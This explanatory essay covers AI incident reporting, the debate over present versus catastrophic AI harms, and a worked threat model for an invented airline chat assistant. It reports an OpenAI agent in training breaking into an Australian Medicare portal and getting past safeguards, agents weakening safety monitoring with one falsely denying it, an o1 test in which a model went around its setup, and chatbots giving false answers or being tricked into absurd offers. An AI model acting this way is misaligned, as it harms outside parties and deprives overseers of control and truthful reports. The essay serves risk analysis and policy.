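| What happens next | Others learn from the reports | The company investigates and updates its report | Possible fines |

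The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, which they are less likely to do if the body receiving their reports can fine them. Pilots can report near misses to NASA with less fear because it does not regulate airlines. Accountability requires a body that can punish, and victims have good reason to want one. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both goals, and they suggest that governments may need separate systems.

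They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the US aviation authority's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7%. AI has no comparable system. Some developers don't even have a form for users to report harm. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely report incidents themselves.

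By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. Australia decided to adopt one too after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said developers would have to report hacks and other serious incidents, let outside experts test their systems and publish their safety plans. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that a new regulator will be able to impose large fines. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also have to carry out risk assessments. None of this is in force, and the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches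 health system* (2026) gives 2027 as the starting date for the new laws.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), is more cautious about reporting than the announcement. It recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The recommendation is broad, though, and includes cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Such reports could warn planners before anyone is hurt.

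Another recommendation could discourage near-miss reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a suggested "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models' harmful conduct. An engineer who reports a near miss might then give prosecutors evidence. The offence may still be justified, but it strengthens the case for a separate, protected reporting channel like the one in aviation.

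### Present harms, future catastrophes

The people who write rules like these have to divide limited effort between harms that have already happened and harms that nobody has seen yet, and AI researchers disagree sharply about how.

One side gives priority to present harms because the evidence for them is best. A planner can name the victims, trace what happened and check whether a remedy works. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracts from the harm AI systems already do. Engineers' time is also limited, and work on an imagined superintelligence leaves less of it for problems such as a biased hiring tool.

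The opposing view is that the worst risks have no incident record, and that waiting for one would be reckless. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, so a clean record over that period is little evidence that the risk is absent. The EU code adopts a version of this reasoning by applying its precautionary principle particularly to systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data.

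The weakness of this argument is that an empty record is equally consistent with every imagined danger. The argument justifies looking into a risk, but it doesn't help a planner decide which of a hundred imagined risks to spend money on. That decision requires some evidence about the intermediate steps, such as a test in which a model resists being shut down.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, rejects the sharp division between present harms and catastrophic risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one. In the second type, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. If she is right, work on present harms also addresses catastrophic risk.

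Her argument depends on whether societies repair the damage as fast as it arrives. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage a year. If institutions repair a fifth of all outstanding damage each year, the total levels off at 50 units, where repairs match new damage. If they can never repair more than 8 units a year, the total grows by at least 2 every year without limit. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between areas such as public trust and computer security. Her account is a reason to look for harms that weaken society's ability to repair other harms, such as damage to courts or the press.

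Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim about distraction in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, and participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

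This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the critics are also concerned about how companies, funders and governments spend money and staff time, which, unlike worry, are limited. The EU code is a better place to look for that kind of displacement. It requires companies to assess four mostly extreme risks, but to assess bias and privacy only if they qualify.

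### OpenAI's agents as a test case

The agent incidents of 2026 allow a rough test of these positions, because people had made predictions beforehand. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The Medicare breach is the best documented.

On 18 June, an OpenAI model found a way to make an Australian Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. The model reached four government systems, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog that draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account. *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (CNA, 2026) reported that the model was still in training and had bypassed safeguards. It opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI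 Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications "minor".

Earlier records and earlier theory each anticipated different parts of this event:

| Part of the event | Earlier incident records | Laboratory tests and theory |
|---|---|---|
| A public server ran a stranger's instructions | Familiar from ordinary hacking | Not needed |
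| An AI agent did something harmful that nobody had requested | Known, in systems it had permission to use | Predicted |
| A model in training broke into an outsider's system | No well-known precedent | Largely predicted |
| The victim learned of it months later | Familiar from earlier data leaks | Rarely discussed |

A security analyst with a STRIDE checklist and no knowledge of AI could have found the problem in the first row, which was that the server gave strangers too many privileges. The remedy is the same whether the intruder is a person or a model.

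Records of earlier agent failures would have helped less. In one case from 2025 that Wei and Heim mention, an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A planner who read about it would restrict what agents can do inside the systems they work on, but would be less likely to ask whether a model could attack someone with no connection to the developer. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the Medicare case was the first of its kind reported to any government.

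But that possibility had appeared in a laboratory. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target server had failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a control interface left open by mistake, and used it to get the answer by another route. OpenAI linked this to an old theoretical idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gain extra access or resources. The model stayed within the test setup, so the exercise was a warning but not an exact forecast. The EU code listed both loss of control and cyber offence eleven months before the breach.

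The incident record predicted the delay better than it predicted anything else about the breach. OpenAI noticed the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after a separate incident at Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

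A strict deadline would have shortened the delay by only about three weeks. The EU code, for example, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but those days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and roughly two of the three months passed before OpenAI noticed anything. A duty that begins with awareness also gives companies little reason to search their own logs, so a reporting law also needs to require regular checks.

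The government was slow too. Staff read the email the next day, but the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. PM&C found that official procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one.

On this evidence, people who start from present harms were right about the weak server and the slow disclosure, which remain the easiest parts to fix, and people who look beyond the record were right about the cause. The case is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, since a model that can exploit one badly protected website may be far from able to disable a power grid. But old records can mislead planners about likelihood too. Australia's cyber security minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. A planner who relied on the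 earlier figure would badly underestimate the risk.

Kasirzadeh's account is harder to test with these incidents. Nineteen minor cases count as accumulation only if each one makes the next more likely or harder to repair. Some repair took place here, since the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach, which led Australia to propose new rules.

OpenAI has also added the failure to its routine testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. This should make a repeat of the Medicare breach less likely, but it covers only one route to harm. In October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely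 denied doing so. An agent can weaken monitoring without leaving the network, so the company needs a separate scenario and test for it.

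## A worked threat model for a customer-service assistant

Larkway Air is an invented airline that plans to put a chat assistant on its website. The assistant will answer questions about the airline's policies, read customers' bookings and pay refunds. Every figure about Larkway is invented, but the incidents and studies its team draws on are real.

### Step 1: map the system

No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter on securing AI, sorts the parts of a simple AI service into zones of low, medium and high trust. Here is Larkway's version:

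| Part | What it handles | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Anything a visitor types | Low |
| Identity check | Booking reference and surname | Medium |
| Policy pages | Rules on fares, delays and refunds | High |
| Booking records | Names, contact details, itineraries, special requests | High |
| Refund tool | Payments of up to $500 (invented) | High |

The language model reads text from all of these parts, which makes two of the "high" labels doubtful. Passengers type their own special requests, so a booking record can contain a prompt injection. The policy pages come from the airline but may still be wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) identified three gaps in the airline rules used in a common test of AI agents. One rule offered $50 for a delay to passengers who wanted to change or cancel their booking, but nothing to those who kept it.

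The assistant can also put people who never use the chat at risk, such as companions on the same booking, the person who paid and anyone a stranger impersonates. Larkway expects 300,000 conversations a month, or 3.6 million a year (invented figures). That is roughly a quarter of the volume of Air India's assistant, which handles about 40,000 queries a day, according to Microsoft.

### Step 2: choose past incidents by mechanism

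It is better for the team to search an incident database by mechanism, such as an assistant stating a false rule that a customer then relied on. A search for "airline" would return the 2018 case that harmed an airliner's passengers and crew, which has no bearing on a chat assistant.

The best-documented example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the same answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

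Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a flight home for C$845.38. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for it. Moffatt applied on 17 November and spent months trying to get a partial refund. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

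To win, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this cost them money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it effectively treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

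Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been C$670.88.

The case fills most of the scenario template. The cause is partly unknown because Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the false answer could have come from a language model or from a script that an employee wrote. The likelihood is also unknown, since the decision does not mention how many other customers received the same answer.

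A Canadian small-claims decision does not settle the law elsewhere, but *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that American companies could also be liable, under the doctrine of apparent authority. A company's own conduct can lead customers to believe that an agent speaks for it, and a branded chat window in an official customer-service role could do this.

Companies in other industries have had failures with similar mechanisms. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Who Gives A Crap, a toilet-paper company, sent a customer an email with a typo implying that the price per roll would more than double. When the customer questioned it, the company's AI agent confirmed the false price. As in the policy-page problem, the assistant repeated a person's error. Mitchell also describes a Facebook support agent that gave a user an invented case number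 for a request it had never filed.

A customer can also cause the failure on purpose. In December 2023, a man told a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then got it to offer him a $70,000 car for $1. The dealer refused to honour the offer, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*.

The team has only test results for unequal treatment. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used real complaints to a US consumer finance regulator and had language models decide the remedies. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people received slightly more money. Rewording a complaint often changed the sum, but little of that variation was linked to any group. In a simulated complaint about a $399 lounge membership in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), the customer asked for more than the $300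 on offer, and the agent responded by offering $200.

### Step 3: write the scenarios

The system is the same in all five scenarios, so the table leaves that field out. Severity and likelihood follow in the next step.

| Scenario | Cause | Failure | Safeguard that should stop it | Person harmed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False policy | Error: the assistant misreads a rule, or the rule itself is wrong | It offers a refund that Larkway does not give, and the customer buys a ticket because of it | A check of the answer against the rule | The customer | Recorded |
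| Unequal goodwill | Error: the assistant responds to writing style as well as facts | Passengers with the same delay get different sums | A fixed sum for each kind of delay | Whoever gets less | Tests only |
| Record exposure | Attack: someone poses as the customer | The assistant emails an itinerary to the impostor | An identity check before any record opens | The traveller and any companions | Weaknesses shown in other products |
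| Refund fraud | Misuse: a customer invents a bereavement | The assistant pays a refund that Larkway does not owe | A request for documents; a limit on automatic refunds | Larkway | A similar trick at a car dealer, with no payout |
| Confused agents | Error: a customer's own AI agent misreads a request | It cancels a flight that the customer wanted to keep | Confirmation from the customer in person | The customer | None: a hazard |

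The last scenario is based on a warning from United Airlines. In November 2026, the airline announced that it would block customers' AI agents from managing bookings (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*). United said the agents could make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend frequent-flyer miles. Larkway's team knows of no recorded case, but the scenario is plausible enough to include.

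### Step 4: rate and rank

MIT's severity scale would put almost every case here at level 1, because its lowest financial level covers losses of up to $10,000. Larkway therefore uses its own scale for the harm from a single case, with a matching scale for likelihood (both invented):

| Level | Severity of one case | Cases per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $100 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 | $100 to $1,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
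| 3 | $1,000 to $10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | $10,000 to $100,000, or danger to a person | 10 to 100 |
| 5 | Over $100,000, or a death | Over 100 |

Each likelihood starts as a range. For false policy, suppose that 20,000 of every 100,000 conversations concern fares or refunds, and that the assistant gets the rule wrong in 0.5% of those, or 100 conversations. If between 10% and 40% of these customers lose money by relying on the answer, the range is 10 to 40 cases per 100,000 conversations. The central estimate is the geometric mean, √(10 × 40) = 20, because the high figure is a multiple of the low one.

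A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, and each cell has a priority. In a common version, the priority is the two levels multiplied together:

| Scenario (all figures invented) | Severity | Cases per 100,000 | Central estimate | Likelihood level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False policy | 2 | 10 to 40 | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Record exposure | 4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
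| Refund fraud | 2 | 2.5 to 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Unequal goodwill | 1 | 250 to 4,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Confused agents | 2 | 0.05 to 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The order changes when the team replaces the levels with estimated losses. Here are the same scenarios over 3.6 million conversations:

| Scenario (all figures invented) | Cases a year | Loss per case | Loss a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal goodwill | 36,000 | $15 | $540,000 | $135,000 to $2.16 million |
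| False policy | 720 | $400 | $288,000 | $144,000 to $576,000 |
| Record exposure | 7.2 | $20,000 | $144,000 | $72,000 to $288,000 |
| Refund fraud | 180 | $300 | $54,000 | $27,000 to $108,000 |
| Confused agents | 18 | $600 | $10,800 | $1,080 to $108,000 |

Refund fraud scores higher than unequal goodwill in the matrix, 6 against 5, but causes only a tenth as much loss. If the figures for loss per case are right, unequal goodwill causes more loss anywhere within the two likelihood ranges, because its lowest estimated loss is above the highest for fraud. Larkway might also prefer the matrix's order for a bad reason, since the airline pays for fraud while its customers pay for unequal goodwill.

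Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this kind of error is built into the method. A matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. Matrices perform worst, sometimes worse than a random ranking, when frequent risks are mild and severe ones are rare, which is common in customer service.

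*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox and colleagues. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the second leak as the higher risk, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

Larkway should add its levels rather than multiply them. Each level covers values about ten times as large as the one below, so the levels behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. The sums are 6 each for unequal goodwill, false policy and record exposure, 5 for refund fraud and 4 for confused agents. Apart from the three-way tie, this ranking matches the order of the estimated losses. Addition works only because every step on both scales is a factor of ten.

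Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to find faults in a design. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection in advance, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different values. Under the car industry's criteria, a dangerous fault and a cosmetic fault that each affect one vehicle in three can both score 360 if the cosmetic one is harder to detect before production. Krisper adds that easy detection greatly lowers a fault's score without making the hazard any smaller.

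Wheeler would sort by severity first and use likelihood only to break ties. This avoids bad arithmetic, but it would put unequal goodwill last at Larkway, because a $15 loss can never outrank a $300 one, no matter how many people it affects.

Krisper recommends replacing matrices with full estimates that include ranges. The team ranks scenarios by estimated loss because a colleague can dispute the $15 or look for better data, whereas a score of 5 hides the assumption behind it. Larkway's loss figures are still guesses, and a matrix is quicker to fill in. The team also requires a safeguard before release for any scenario at severity level 4 or 5, whatever its rank. Record exposure needs that protection because a violent former partner could use an itinerary to find someone.

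The order of the top two is unsettled. Their ranges overlap, and some people would rank 720 losses of $400 above 36,000 losses of $15 because each victim suffers more.

### Step 5: attach safeguards, tests and signals

| Scenario | Safeguard | Test before release | Signal to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal goodwill | Software sets the sum from the length and cause of the delay | The same complaint in many styles | Different payments to passengers on the same cancelled flight |
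| False policy | The answer displays the rule itself; Larkway honours reasonable reliance on a wrong answer | Thousands of real customer questions, graded against the rules | Refused claims in which the customer cites the chat |
| Record exposure | The assistant can open a record only after login and can write only to the address on file | Two test accounts, each trying to reach the other's booking | One device asking about many bookings |

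An easier safeguard against unequal goodwill payments would be to rewrite every complaint in a standard style before the model reads it. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* tested this and found that it reduced some gaps, reversed others and did not make individual decisions stable. Not letting the model set the payment is more reliable. The test should still include complaints in which an important fact changes, to confirm that the payment changes too. Outsiders can run a similar test using the method in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), which requires only the ability to send messages. The researchers tried it on Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus.

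For refunds and cancellations, software outside the model can check each action against the rules and block those that break them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail ones. When agents tried to break a rule, the software improved compliance without reducing the number of tasks they completed. The check typically took less than a thousandth of a second. However, it does not cover what an assistant tells people. It would not have helped Moffatt, because Air Canada's chatbot only gave an answer.

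That is why Larkway also plans to honour wrong answers. On the invented figures, this shifts $288,000 a year in losses from customers to the airline, which gives the airline a reason to correct the errors. The word "reasonable" excludes people like the man who got a chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1.

The size of a test limits which failures it can detect. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Ryanair tried five models on 12,000 real customer questions. At a 0.5% error rate, a test of that size would produce about 60 errors, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly 0.4% and 0.6%. But exposure of customer records, at 0.2 cases per 100,000 conversations, would appear in only about one in 40 such tests, so testers have to try to cause it deliberately.

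A high benchmark score does not replace a threat model. The airline test in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has 50 scored cases, and policy compliance does not count towards the final score. An assistant that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of up to about 6%. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an agent that offered a customer a cancellation and a $100 certificate, neither of which the airline's policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the agent never made the cancellation. It scored full marks because the booking database ended in the right state.

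Customer satisfaction is a poor signal for a similar reason. Microsoft reports a 97% success rate for Air India's assistant, but a customer who gets a false answer they wanted to hear would probably leave the chat happy.

### Step 6: revise after an incident elsewhere

Suppose Larkway's team finishes this ranking and then learns of a real case at Instagram. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their accounts. An outsider could ask the tool to send a password reset link for someone else's account to a new email address. Because of a bug, the software did not check whether the address belonged to the account. The outsider could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

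The attacks ran from about 17 April to 31 May 2026 and compromised up to 20,225 accounts, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Meta calls that figure an upper bound because some people who reset passwords may have been the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the flaw affected about 34,000 users, including roughly 20,000 whose accounts were compromised.

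Meta said that the tool worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. The mechanism still matches Larkway's record exposure scenario, in which an assistant sends something private to an unverified address. The first estimate assumed isolated impostors, but at Instagram a single flaw exposed about 450 accounts a day for more than six weeks.

The team estimates a 1% to 4% chance each year that Larkway has a similar flaw and that attackers find it, and assumes that they would reach 1,800 bookings before anyone noticed (both figures are invented). This adds 18 to 72 expected cases a year to the team's range, or 0.5 to 2 per 100,000 conversations.

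| Record exposure (all figures invented) | Cases per 100,000 | Central estimate | Loss a year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 | $144,000 | 3 |
| After the Instagram case | 0.6 to 2.4 | 1.2 | $864,000 | 1 |
| After Larkway tests its own address check and finds no flaw | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | $216,000 | 3 |

The last row assumes that a successful test cuts the chance of such a flaw to a tenth. The yearly average also hides large variation, since most years would have no mass attack and a bad year would have 1,800 victims.

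The move to first place also assumes that each new case costs as much as the old ones. The first estimate of $20,000 per case reflected the danger from someone who wants to find a particular person, but criminals who take over accounts in bulk probably want frequent-flyer miles. If each of their victims lost $3,000, the total would be $252,000 and the scenario would stay third. Larkway should run the test either way, because two test accounts cost almost nothing.

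### Where each number comes from

| Number | Best source |
|---|---|
| Whether the path from cause to harm is possible | Incident record |
| Loss in one case, such as Moffatt's C$650.88 | Incident record |
| How long a flaw can go unnoticed | Incident record |
| Conversations a year, and the share about refunds | Larkway's usage data |
| How often the assistant misstates a rule | Tests before release, then samples of real chats |
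| How much payments vary with writing style | Tests with matched complaints |
| How many customers rely on a wrong answer | Usage data: what they bought after the chat |
| The chance that attackers find a flaw | Judgement |
| The money value of a person's safety | Judgement |

The incident record doesn't include any of the rates per 100,000 conversations. It gives Instagram's 20,225 accounts but not how many people used the support tool, and it describes Moffatt's case but not how many people asked about bereavement fares.

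Estimates for fraud and attacks will still depend partly on judgement even with good data, because fraudsters and attackers adapt. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because attackers research their options before choosing one. People who cheat on refunds can do the same on a smaller scale. If Larkway starts asking for documents for refunds above $200, it should expect more claims for $199. The airline therefore needs to revise its fraud estimate whenever it changes a limit.
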